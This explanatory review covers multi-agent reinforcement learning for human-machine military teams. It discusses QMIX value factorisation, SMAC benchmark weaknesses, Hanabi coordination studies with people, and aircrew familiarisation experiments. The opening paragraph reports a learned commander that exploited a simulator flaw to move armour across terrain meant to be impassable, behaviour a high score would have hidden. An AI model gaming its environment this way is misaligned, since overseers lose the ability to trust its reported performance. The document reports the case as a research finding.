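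Training can also teach a commander to exploit flaws in the simulator. In early experiments, the commander sent armour across terrain that was supposed to be impassable, because a flaw let it through. A high score would not have revealed this exploit, and Goecks and colleagues note that researchers often find such exploits only when they examine the trained policy's behaviour closely.

### How QMIX builds a team value

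In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each friendly unit has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes 14 small battles against the game's scripted opponent. The battles involve no economic management. Units have to learn tactics such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time, or retreating just far enough ahead of a pursuer to avoid damage.

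Even a small battle has too many joint actions to evaluate one by one. When five marines fight six, each living marine can move in four directions, stop, or shoot at one of six enemies. That makes 11 actions per marine and 161,051 combinations for all five, though some will be unavailable because the target is out of range.

Value factorisation gets round this by learning a value function for each agent and combining the results into a value for the team. The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds them up. QMIX, which the same researchers introduced in 2018, combines them with a small neural network f, the mixing network:

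Q_tot = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ; s)

Qₐ is agent a's estimate of an action's value, given only what that agent has seen and done. Q_tot estimates the value of the joint action, and s is the full state, which is available only during centralised training. Other networks use s to set the weights in f, so each agent's effect on Q_tot can vary with the situation.

QMIX trains Q_tot much as MADDPG trains its critic, but the target uses the value of the best next joint action. The error gradient passes back through f into each agent's own network. After training, f is no longer needed, and each unit takes the action that maximizes its own Qₐ.

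For that to work, the actions that look best individually must also make up the joint action with the highest Q_tot. QMIX ensures this through a condition known as monotonicity:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0, for every agent a

In words, raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the weights of f at zero or above. With five marines, finding the best joint action then takes 55 individual values instead of 161,051 joint ones. (The guarantee concerns the *estimated* team value. If the estimate is wrong, the agents will agree on the wrong action.)

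A small game shows the advantage of QMIX over VDN, which adds the agents' values together. One agent first chooses between a safe option, which always gives the team a reward of 7, and a riskier one, which gives 8 if both agents then choose action B and 0 or 1 otherwise. VDN estimated the best outcome of the riskier option at 6.51, so it chose the safe option. QMIX correctly estimated it at 8 and chose the riskier option.

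But monotonicity means that if an agent ranks attacking above holding, the team value must preserve that ranking whatever the teammate does at that moment. QMIX therefore can't represent a situation in which two units must choose at the same time and each should attack if its partner attacks and hold if its partner holds. Agents can still respond to what they saw a teammate do earlier, since each Qₐ depends on the agent's history.

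### A joint assault that neither unit will start

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, tested the problem with a game for two agents who each choose one of three actions at the same time. Imagine two units facing a defended position. Action A is to attack, and B and C are two ways of staying back. The payoffs to the team are:

| | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
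| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If both units attack, they succeed and the team earns 8. If only one attacks, the defenders can concentrate on it and the team loses 12. If neither attacks, nothing happens.

Early in training, both units act almost at random. Against a partner that picks each of its three actions equally often, attacking earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.33, while either way of staying back earns (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4. Attacking therefore looks like the worst choice, even though it is part of the best plan. As each unit attacks less often, its partner has even more reason to stay back.

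If the partner attacks with probability p, attacking earns an average of 8p − 12(1 − p) and staying back earns −12p, so attacking is better when p is above 0.375. A random partner attacks with a probability of 0.333, so the units start just below this threshold.

Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this game for 20,000 steps, with the agents choosing actions at random throughout. QMIX estimated the value of the joint attack at −8.08 instead of 8, and the learned policy was to stay back for a payoff of 0. Lack of experience can't explain this, because the pair would have tried the joint attack about 2,200 times.

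The figure of −8 is the average of the five of the nine cells that involve an attack ((8 − 48) / 5). Once both agents rank attacking last, the joint attack can't have a higher value than a lone one under monotonicity, so QMIX gives all five cells roughly the same value.

*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) attributes the failure to the fact that a monotonic function can't express this table. That is true but can't be the whole explanation, because QMIX also can't express Rashid and colleagues' table with rows (2, 1) and (1, 8), yet it still finds the 8. In Son and colleagues' game, a monotonic table could give the joint attack its correct value of 8 and every other cell −6. Its total squared error would be 288, compared with 320 for a table with −8 in the five attack cells and 0 elsewhere, so the table that leads to the right choice fits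 better. QMIX probably missed it because its early estimates ranked attacking last for both agents and training never corrected this.

*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) uses the same game with a prize of 12 instead of 8. Attacking and staying back now both average −4 against a random partner, which removes the early bias, but QMIX still estimated the value of the joint attack at −12. A method without the monotonic constraint recovered the whole payoff table.

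Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, also solves the game. It learns an unrestricted team value alongside the individual ones, which lets it represent a joint commitment, and it found the 8. But when Rashid and colleagues tried QTRAN in StarCraft, it did poorly in a battle with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, and it learned far more slowly than QMIX in a smaller battle.

The failure also appears in a setting closer to the Army's chases. Son and colleagues rewarded predators when two or more caught a prey together and penalised them when one caught it alone. Predators trained with QMIX learned to hunt when the penalty was small, but four predators trained with a larger penalty learned to run away from the prey.

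In practice, military units solve much of this problem by communicating. A commander can set a time for the attack, or one unit can wait until it sees the other move. Rashid and colleagues describe an extension of QMIX called MAVEN, in which the agents share a randomly chosen signal at the start of each battle to try out a plan together. It did significantly better on some SMAC maps. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a StarCraft scenario in which an aircraft has to tell ten ground units where an enemy is, and all ten must attack to defeat it. Jamming would bring the problem back. So could a soldier who joins later, because a unit that learned among hesitant partners may hold back even if the soldier would have attacked every time.

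### Winning without looking

SMAC researchers measure success mainly by win rate, the share of test battles in which the learned team destroys the enemy before time runs out. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, QMIX had the highest win rate overall and led on up to eight of the 14 maps. Later methods came close to winning every battle on most maps.

In *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), several of the researchers behind SMAC examined what these scores meant. They trained policies that were told only which unit they controlled and how many time steps had passed in the battle. Such a policy can't see the enemy or its teammates, so it can only carry out a memorised timetable.

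With MAPPO, a widely used actor-critic method, these blind policies did as well as normal ones on several maps, including the one with three Stalkers and five Zealots per side. On harder maps they usually did worse, though some still won often. At least one of MAPPO and QMIX learned a good blind policy on all but four maps.

The original SMAC maps always use the same units in the same starting positions. Rashid and colleagues listed randomness as a feature of SMAC because the enemy's behaviour and the delay between shots vary a little, but on many maps this variation was too small to matter. A team could therefore learn a fixed sequence of actions that fit together perfectly without any unit responding to another. If a soldier working with that team arrived a few seconds late, the units wouldn't adjust.

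The experiment shows that blind policies can win, but not that ordinary policies ignore what they see. To test the second possibility, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict the Q-values of trained QMIX teams with all information about units hidden. For most of a battle, the error was only about 5–10% of the average value. Information about units apparently added little to QMIX's estimates, though small differences in value can still decide which action an agent takes.

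SMACv2 randomises the types of unit and their starting positions before each battle, and gives units their true ranges from the game. The researchers trained four methods for 10 million steps. The blind policy failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles when the sides were equal, but very few when the enemy had extra units, especially in battles of 20 units against 23.

In a further test, only the first unit to spot an enemy could see it for the rest of the battle, so its teammates had to work out from its behaviour where to shoot. Six learned units facing five enemies under these conditions struggled to win even a modest share of battles. The same methods came close to solving some of the maps when every unit could see enemies normally.

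These scores come from 2022 methods and don't show how well the best current methods would do. MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped. Later work clarifies the algorithms more than the scores. In 2025, *Beyond Monotonicity* showed that QMIX still had difficulty with joint commitment, while other methods avoided it. Amato cautions that QMIX may be unable to approximate the true team value in some problems.

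Even SMACv2 is a fairly gentle test of brittleness, because it draws units from the same distribution in training and testing, the enemy is still the built-in opponent, and the teammates have all trained together. The Army has also begun to vary its maps. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), which is mainly about deceiving learned commanders, adds a map of the National Training Center in California with starting forces that researchers can randomise. The 2024 work on a shared operational picture includes versions of the Tiger Claw map that differ from those used in training.

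### From winning battles to working with soldiers

The laboratory's later projects give people a larger role. The 2022 paper *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* uses one person's demonstration to train control of several kinds of unit in Tiger Claw. COA-GPT replaces the learned commander with a language model that drafts courses of action and can take corrections in plain language. It tests the drafts on the Tiger Claw map.

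Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director’s Future Ventures (FY21)*, built a separate war game, ARL Battlespace, in which people and AI agents can play on both sides. They left out the details of local terrain so that players would face more decisions about cooperation and deception. They called existing algorithms "woefully inadequate" for complex decisions, a judgement that predates today's language-model agents. But they also pointed out that an AI teammate has to adapt to a person who is adapting to it at the same time. Fighting a scripted enemy doesn't pose that problem.

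By 2024, the laboratory had turned this into a research agenda. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) want commanders to be able to correct a plan, demonstrate a better one or forbid certain actions while the system is learning. They note that most existing methods learn from one person, or treat advice from several people as if it came from one. A headquarters has many specialists who may disagree, and its staff move on to other posts. Few methods at the time let people guide large groups of learning agents.

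They also ask how people and AI should divide the work. A person might supervise the AI, work alongside it or check its output, and the best arrangement may change as time runs short or information becomes less certain. In one experiment they cite, scheduling teams worked best when a person mediated between the human and AI members. Their own paper is a proposal and doesn't test these arrangements in a command post.

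We can't answer these questions from a win rate. It doesn't measure how many units survived, since SMAC counts a victory with one unit left the same as a victory with no losses. The Army experiments report casualties, but their human player commanded Blue in place of the machine, so they didn't test whether an officer would understand the machine's orders, notice a bad one or correct it in time.

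A SMAC team may win every battle because each unit has learned exactly where its teammates will be, but a soldier fighting beside those units would not be in the same places. Researchers could test for this dependence by replacing a single unit with a person, or with a competent unit from a separate training run, and measuring how far the win rate falls. SMAC's standard evaluation includes neither replacement.

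## Hanabi: what happened when people played with learned partners

Researchers have made both of those replacements in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, by pairing learned agents with agents from separate training runs and with people. Most of the agents are RL policies, and they are usually compared with a bot that follows handwritten rules. The people played on a computer, so none of this evidence comes from field trials.

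The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds a pile for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. In the two-player game each player has five cards and holds them facing outwards, so you see your partner's cards but never your own. On your turn you do one of the following:

- Play a card. If it isn't the next one its pile needs, the team loses one of its three lives.
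- Discard a card, which earns back a hint token.
- Spend one of eight hint tokens to point out every card of one colour, or of one number, in your partner's hand.

The rules forbid any other communication. Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a partner who tells you that one of your cards is green. If the two of you have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play it"; otherwise, you learn only the card's colour.

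MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, used Hanabi in Mission-Ready Reinforcement Learning, a project it ran with the Air Force and MIT. The project studies what has kept collaborative AI from moving beyond games into practical work such as missile defence. Hanabi suits this because the score depends heavily on how well partners infer each other's intentions. The ban on talking also keeps people from liking or disliking a bot for how it speaks.

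### The lever game

Self-play pairs an agent with copies of itself, and the copies can settle on any code that raises their score. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem with a much smaller game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and one is worth 0.9. The players score the lever's value if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise.

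Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1.0. Which one they choose depends on chance during training, but they score 1.0 every time. When agents from two separate runs are paired, they match only 1 time in 9, so they score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 by both choosing the 0.9 lever, which any agent can pick out because its reward is different. Self-play doesn't find this solution because an agent that can count on its partner to choose the same 1.0 lever has no reason to accept 0.9.

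Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting agents to work together at their first meeting, with no time to learn each other's habits. In the strict version, both agents come from separate runs of the same training method, and cross-play measures how well they coordinate.

Self-play uses the ordinary team objective, which for two agents is the highest expected reward J(π¹, π²). Other-Play changes the partner:

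π* = argmax over π of E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Here φ is a symmetry of the game, meaning a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rewards and the probability of every event unchanged. Φ is the set of all such symmetries, and each counts equally in the average.

In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers in 362,880 ways, but it can't move the 0.9 lever. If the policy is to pull lever 4, the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine equally often, and the average reward is 1/9. A policy of pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 because the shuffling doesn't affect it. Agents trained with Other-Play therefore all choose the 0.9 lever, which Hu and colleagues confirmed in 30 training runs.

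In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to permute the five colours. In each training game, the program gives each agent its own random colour scheme, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. This prevents the agents from learning that a blue hint means "discard your first card".

Other-Play still allows conventions that treat all colours alike. One of the agents that Hu and colleagues trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", but the objective also allows a different run in which the same hint points to the first card. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove that several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score, so the method isn't the optimal solution that its inventors had claimed. A tie-breaking rule repairs the proof, but Treutlein and colleagues point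 out that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Like the search robots' quarter-turn, these private codes serve the task that the designers set, so they aren't collusion.

### Scores with machines and with people

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects the published scores for two-player games. Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) is a self-play method from 2019. One version also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable, as does the Other-Play agent in the table.

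| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| SmartBot (rule-based) | 23.0 | – | – |

SAD's fall from 24.0 to 3.0 is an example of the lever problem in a full game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed Hanabi as a test for AI, reports a similar result for earlier methods. Independently trained agents scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

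Siu and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because researchers used different numbers of games and different pools of partners. The cross-play figures for the three learned agents also leave out the worst of the 12 agents in each group. With all 12 included, SAD scores 2.5 and Other-Play 22.1.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two, which is good evidence that it was the better partner. The average scores need more care, because Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all three lives. This happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. Many Hanabi studies score such games as zero, which would have capped the averages at 13.75 for Other-Play and 3.75 for self-play.

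The same test casts doubt on cross-play as a substitute for testing with people. The self-play bot scored 21.0 in cross-play, about 1.5 points less than Other-Play, but with people it scored 6.6 points less. Hu and colleagues consider a high cross-play score necessary for playing well with people. That may be right, but a small difference in cross-play is evidently little help in predicting how large the difference will be with people.

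*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average score of 17 for human pairs on the website Hanab.live. But *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) released a research dataset of two-player games from the same site that average 23.4, with none below 13. Online records are hard to interpret because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* notes, players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. So the Other-Play bot's 15.8 could be close to what two people score together, or well below it.

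### The 2021 experiment: similar scores, different opinions

In an experiment at Lincoln Laboratory, Siu and colleagues paired people with the Other-Play bot, which had the best cross-play score of any agent, and with SmartBot, which had the best self-play score of any rule-based agent. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

Each of the 29 participants played a practice game and then two blocks of three games, one block with each bot. The experiment was single-blind, so participants didn't know which bot they had, and the researchers varied which bot came first. Participants rated their partner after every game and compared the two bots at the end.

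The choice of bot did not significantly affect the score (p = 0.709), but participants favoured SmartBot on every question about preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill. Responses were evenly split only on mental workload, and comments suggest some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. After several wasted hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

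The bots may still have differed in quality, even though the effect was not significant. Individual results varied a lot, and of the five people with the largest gaps between their totals, four did better with Other-Play. Even the three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

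The MIT Lincoln Laboratory article about the study says all 29 participants clearly preferred the rule-based partner. The paper supports the weaker claim that the average preference was significant.

The 19 self-rated experts gave Other-Play much lower ratings than the 10 novices did for teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. They also point out that experience was significantly correlated with score for SmartBot but not for Other-Play. This adds little because the two correlations were similar, at 0.25 and 0.19.

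People may have preferred SmartBot to Other-Play more because it followed familiar conventions than because it wasn't a learned agent. SmartBot follows conventions that human players commonly use, while Other-Play was trained without examples of human play. The experiment varied both the conventions and whether the bot had learned them, so it doesn't show that people dislike learned partners.

### The 2025 follow-up

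*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for properties of an agent that would predict, before anyone had played with it, what people would think of it. A designer could then build those properties into the agent's reward.

The researchers had a large collection of bots play each other, 125 games for each pairing, and then chose eight to play with people. Three followed handwritten rules: SmartBot, a simpler one called HolmesBot, and one that chose legal moves at random. The other five were learned agents: Other-Play, Any-Play (which gets an extra reward for diversity in training) and three versions of off-belief learning, a method explained below. The 241 participants each played four games with one bot and four with another, and the first game with each didn't count. The teamwork rating was the sum of six answers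 about teamwork, trust and predictability. Participants were paid by the point, so they had a reason to care about the score.

The correlations with the teamwork rating were as follows, leaving out the random bot:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same training method | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other kinds of bot | 0.05 (not significant) |
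| Variety of moves | 0.30 |
| Dependence of a move on the partner's last move | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |
| Playing a card it knows is playable | 0.17 |
| Playing a card it knows is unplayable | 0.06 (not significant) |

Variety of moves is the entropy of the bot's actions, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is how often it makes move x. A bot that always discarded would score 0, and one that used all 20 moves equally often would score about 3. Dependence on the partner's last move is the mutual information between one player's move and the other's next move, I(aₜᴬ; aₜ₊₁ᴮ). Siu and colleagues fitted a curve with a peak in the middle for this measure because they expected people to dislike both a partner that ignores them and one that responds only to their latest move.

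These correlations are weak. Even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in ratings, and the score with people accounts for about 4%. Siu and colleagues conclude that no single measure predicts preferences well. They find it surprising that games between machines (0.23) predicted people's ratings slightly better than the score with people did (0.20), but the comparison isn't fair because the 0.23 covers only the learned bots.

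Each measure taken from games between machines has only one value per bot, so without the random bot these correlations are based on at most seven bots, however many people rated them. A different seven could have given quite different results. The bots' properties also tend to be correlated with each other, which makes it hard to tell which of them people were reacting to.

The paper's most dramatic estimate is that ratings fall by 26% of the scale with a one-point rise in the percentage of moves in which a bot discards a card it knows is playable. But none of the seven bots did this in more than about half a per cent of its moves, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. Participants could also press a button when they found a move questionable, which gives more direct evidence that people notice a bot's blunders. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the bot had played a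 card, the bot had known that the card was unplayable.

The follow-up's results differ from those of 2021 in two ways. First, the off-belief bots received some of the highest ratings, so people can like a learned partner, even one trained without data from human play. Second, SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings, whereas participants in 2021 had clearly preferred SmartBot. The mix of participants may explain this second difference, since the 2021 group skewed towards experts and its novices had rated the two bots similarly.

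### Training for unfamiliar partners

How well a learned partner plays with people depends a good deal on whom it trained with. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based bot called Piers, and with an RL bot that had trained only with Piers. They rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a six-point scale, and the averages were 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for Piers and 2.4 for the RL bot. Piers's rules came from human play, so people may have found its moves familiar. The result shows how uncooperative a narrowly trained partner can seem, but it isn't a fair test of methods for training bots to play with strangers.

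**Off-belief learning** is one of those methods. It stops agents from reading hidden meanings into each other's moves. The agent learns a policy π₁ on the assumption that all past moves came from some other policy π₀, while all future moves will come from π₁. In simplified form, the value of action a after history hᵢ is

Q(a | hᵢ) = E[ R(s, a) + V₁(next situation) ], with s drawn from B₀(hᵢ)

B₀(hᵢ) gives the odds of each possible state if π₀ made all the earlier moves, and V₁ is the reward to expect from then on if everyone follows π₁. In Hanabi, the training goes like this:

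1. Let π₀ choose moves at random and record many games. A neural network learns from them to guess a player's hidden cards. A random player's hint reveals what it literally says and nothing about the player's intentions, so the network learns only the literal meaning.
2. At each turn in training, draw a possible hand for the learner from this network, and set up an imaginary game in which it holds those cards.
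3. Try the learner's move in the imaginary game, let its partner reply using π₁, and update the value of the move from the result.
4. When π₁ has finished learning, put it in the place of π₀ and repeat. The agent now assumes that its partner gives useful literal hints, and it can draw modest conclusions from them.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with another small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which, earning 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Agents trained by self-play use the lamp, but a lit lamp means a cat in some training runs and a dog in others, so agents from different runs earn 10 points about half the time and lose 10 the rest. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 points with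 any partner trained the same way.

In Hanabi, agents trained with one round of off-belief learning scored 20.9 in both self-play and cross-play, without using any conventions. After four rounds, the scores were 24.1 and 23.8. When paired with a bot trained to imitate human games, the fourth-round agent scored 16.8, well above Other-Play's 8.6 but about seven points below its score with a copy of itself.

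Training with varied partners has a more mixed record. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a pool of different partners, has worked well with people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Any-Play uses similar training, and in the 2025 follow-up it scored 16.1 with other kinds of bot, well above SmartBot's 10.4, but people gave it low ratings. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of Hanabi agents in 2020 but did not get good cross-play scores. Training with a pool prepares an agent for the kinds of partner in it, and a pool of only machines may not include any that play like people.

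**Human data** seems the obvious answer to this. Dizdarević and colleagues used 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab.live to build stand-ins for human players. They trained a network to copy people's moves and then improved it with reinforcement learning, minimising

(1 − λ) × (the usual RL loss) + λ × (distance from the human-like policy)

The second term keeps the agent from drifting into a private code while it learns to play better, and λ sets the strength of that term. Other researchers can download only 3,079 games, and they must register each test before their agent plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins. These limits make it hard to tune an agent to the test.

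Dizdarević and colleagues tested off-belief learning, a partner pool, a method that learns from the human games, and DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025. They conclude that all four still have significant difficulty playing with human-like partners. The finding about DeepSeek-R1 may not hold for newer language models. The human-like partners also represent only one kind of player, since everyone in the dataset used a published set of conventions called H-group. An agent that communicates sensibly but doesn't know those conventions is at a disadvantage with these partners, as a human newcomer would be.

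The best published results with people may come from agents that combine human data with reinforcement learning in a similar way. Siu and colleagues wanted to include such agents in their 2025 experiment but couldn't because the developers hadn't released them. They also consider the approach limited because records of people playing with each other don't show what people do once they have lost trust in a machine, and in 2021 some participants stopped trying.

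### From a card table to a firefight

Agents can form private conventions in any task with several equally good solutions, so the Hanabi results make miscoordination a real concern when soldiers join robots that have trained only with each other. The size of the effect won't carry over to these teams, because Hanabi ends after three mistakes and doesn't let players explain them.

Soldiers can talk, point and use a radio, which would resolve many of the misunderstandings that ruin a game of Hanabi. Under fire they may have no time to talk, or may not hear each other, and then Hanabi is a better comparison. But a soldier whose robot has just stopped in a doorway can't think for a minute before responding, as a Hanabi player can after an odd hint.

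Some of the remedies also depend on features of the game. Designers who use Other-Play have to specify which parts of the task are interchangeable. The rules of Hanabi make the card colours interchangeable, but the two sides of a street differ in cover, light and lines of fire, so there may be few exact symmetries to use. Hu and colleagues can guarantee that separate runs of off-belief learning reach the same policy only when players take turns. If two players act at the same moment, training can settle on either of two equally good answers, as self-play does. Designers can avoid this by treating the moves as if they came in a fixed order, but the choice of order can change the policy, so everyone who builds robots for the team would have to use the same order.

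Human conventions may transfer better, because soldiers already share doctrine, drills and hand signals. The people who played with SmartBot and Piers seemed to get on well with bots that followed familiar practice, and a robot that learns a unit's signals gives soldiers less to learn. The data for this would be hard to get. Dizdarević and colleagues had nearly 150,000 human games because people play Hanabi online for fun, but there is no comparable record of platoons fighting alongside robots.

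Hosea Siu, who led the Lincoln Laboratory experiments, expects experts to dislike AI partners in real operations as they did in the game. His example is a missile-defence assistant, whose users would have 25 years of experience. That is plausible, since such people also rely on recognising familiar patterns, but the evidence so far comes only from card players who rated their own skill. Players may also dislike the partner they perform better with. The three who reached 24 points with Other-Play would have chosen the partner with which they scored less. A commander who considered only soldiers' preferences could likewise choose a machine they perform worse with, but considering only scores could lead to a machine that soldiers switch off.

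The experiments also gave people little time with their partners, usually two to four games. In the 2021 experiment, scores rose from the first block to the second, probably because participants were learning. Soldiers could train with the same robots for weeks, and the next section covers aircrew studies on the effects of this kind of familiarisation. It would work best if the robots' habits stayed the same, but if the robots need retraining, a new self-play run may produce different conventions from those the soldiers have learned.

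## Aircrew and AI teammates in simulated missions and test flights

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting to know a machine partner, reading about it and working with it, in a simulated reconnaissance mission. The machine followed handwritten rules rather than a learned policy, and the 60 participants were students and faculty members who played video games, not aircrew. Military pilots took part in the dogfighting experiments of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which used learned policies and moved from simulators to real jets, but not to combat.

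### A reconnaissance mission with a scripted partner

The participant and the agent each fly one aircraft over a map of unknown targets, and have four minutes to find out which are hostile and what weapons those carry. A long-range sensor identifies targets from a safe distance. To identify a weapon, an aircraft has to fly inside the weapon's range and risk damage. Both aircraft start with 10 health points, but the agent's is tougher. The team scores as follows:

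- 10 points for each target identified and 5 for each weapon
- 70 points for each health point the participant has left at the end
- 15 points for each second left if the team finishes early
- a loss of 400 points if the participant's aircraft is destroyed, or 300 if the agent's is

The agent flies to the nearest target that fits its current priorities, and participants could control it in three ways:

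- In **Auto** mode, two formulas set the priorities. One uses the agent's health and the number of hostile targets nearby to determine whether it should look for weapons as well as targets. The other directs it to the quarter of the map with the most unknown targets, if that quarter has at least seven more than any other.
- In **Priorities** mode, the participant chooses the type of search and the area, and the agent finds its own way.
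- In **Override** mode, the participant sends the agent to a particular point or tells it to hold its position.

Each of the three groups had 20 people. The documentation group read a six-page document about the agent's rules, strengths and weaknesses. A second group played a practice round with the agent. The control group learned only how to give commands. The documentation and control groups also played a practice round, but without the agent. Everyone then played four scored rounds.

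| | No familiarisation | Documentation | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Quiz on the agent's behaviour, out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Bowers and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of these measures, but familiarisation changed how people played. All groups spent more than 70% of the time in Priorities mode, but the documentation group used Override more than the others and Auto less, while the practice group used Auto more, especially in the first two rounds. Both familiarised groups were also quicker to send the agent's tougher aircraft after the weapons. The control group learned to do this during the game, and by the last two rounds the groups played in similar ways. Familiarisation therefore gave people a head start of perhaps two four-minute rounds.

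If the documentation group's scores really did vary less, it was because many of its members gave the agent all the dangerous work. That strategy reliably earns about 1,300 points, with 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. But the agent can't identify every weapon alone in four minutes, so the participant has to take some risks too if the team wants the bonus for finishing early. Many who tried this lost more points to damage than they gained, although the best players earned the bonuses for both finishing early and avoiding damage. The documentation group learned a good strategy from the document but followed it too closely to find a better one.

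### Why practice encouraged experiments but explained less

In the practice round, people could try Auto mode without losing anything. Eight members of the practice group later said Auto worked well, compared with two in the other groups. Six people in those other groups said they had avoided Auto because they didn't understand it and wouldn't risk trying it in a scored round.

Several different rules could produce the same behaviour, so watching the agent doesn't always reveal which rule it follows. One quiz question was whether the agent would turn aside for nearby targets on its way to an area the participant had chosen. This behaviour is easy to see, and 89% of the practice group answered correctly, compared with 80% of the documentation group. Another question was whether the agent would favour an area with six more targets than the others. It wouldn't, because the rule requires seven,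 but someone watching the agent would need to see many cases on either side of the threshold to work that out. Only 47% of the practice group answered this question correctly.

The documentation group did no better on that question (45%), even though the document described the agent's decision rules. Most participants thought the formulas were too complicated to use during play. The quiz question that Bowers and colleagues reproduce has two possible answers. If the other two questions also had two, guessing would give an average of 1.5 out of 3, which is what the control group scored. Understanding may therefore have been shallow in all three groups, though three questions are weak evidence. The interviews give better evidence of a difference between groups. Members of the documentation group were more likely to explain the agent's actions in terms of its internal processes, while the practice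 group mostly described its behaviour.

The practice group also reported significantly more effort and frustration. This may have come from riskier play, since frustration was higher among people whose team took more damage.

People within the groups varied widely in how much they wanted to control the agent. Some never sent it a command in four rounds, while seven steered it from point to point so persistently that they neglected their own aircraft.

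A document like this is harder to write for a learned policy than for a scripted agent, because a neural network's behaviour depends on a huge number of learned weights rather than on rules that someone can list. The document could still usefully describe the rewards, the training partners and the test results. Practice would matter more, but people would learn only how the policy behaves in the situations they practised.

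### AlphaDogfight: a formidable opponent

For the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019–2020, DARPA invited eight teams to build software that could fly an F-16 in simulated one-on-one dogfights, which are close-range battles between fighter aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest and supplied practice opponents. The simplest opponent flew straight and level. A scripted one recognised the state of the fight and chose a prepared response, such as braking sharply so that a pursuer would overshoot. The most advanced had learned by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself.

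In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger in all five fights. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that Heron had trained the agent with reinforcement learning.

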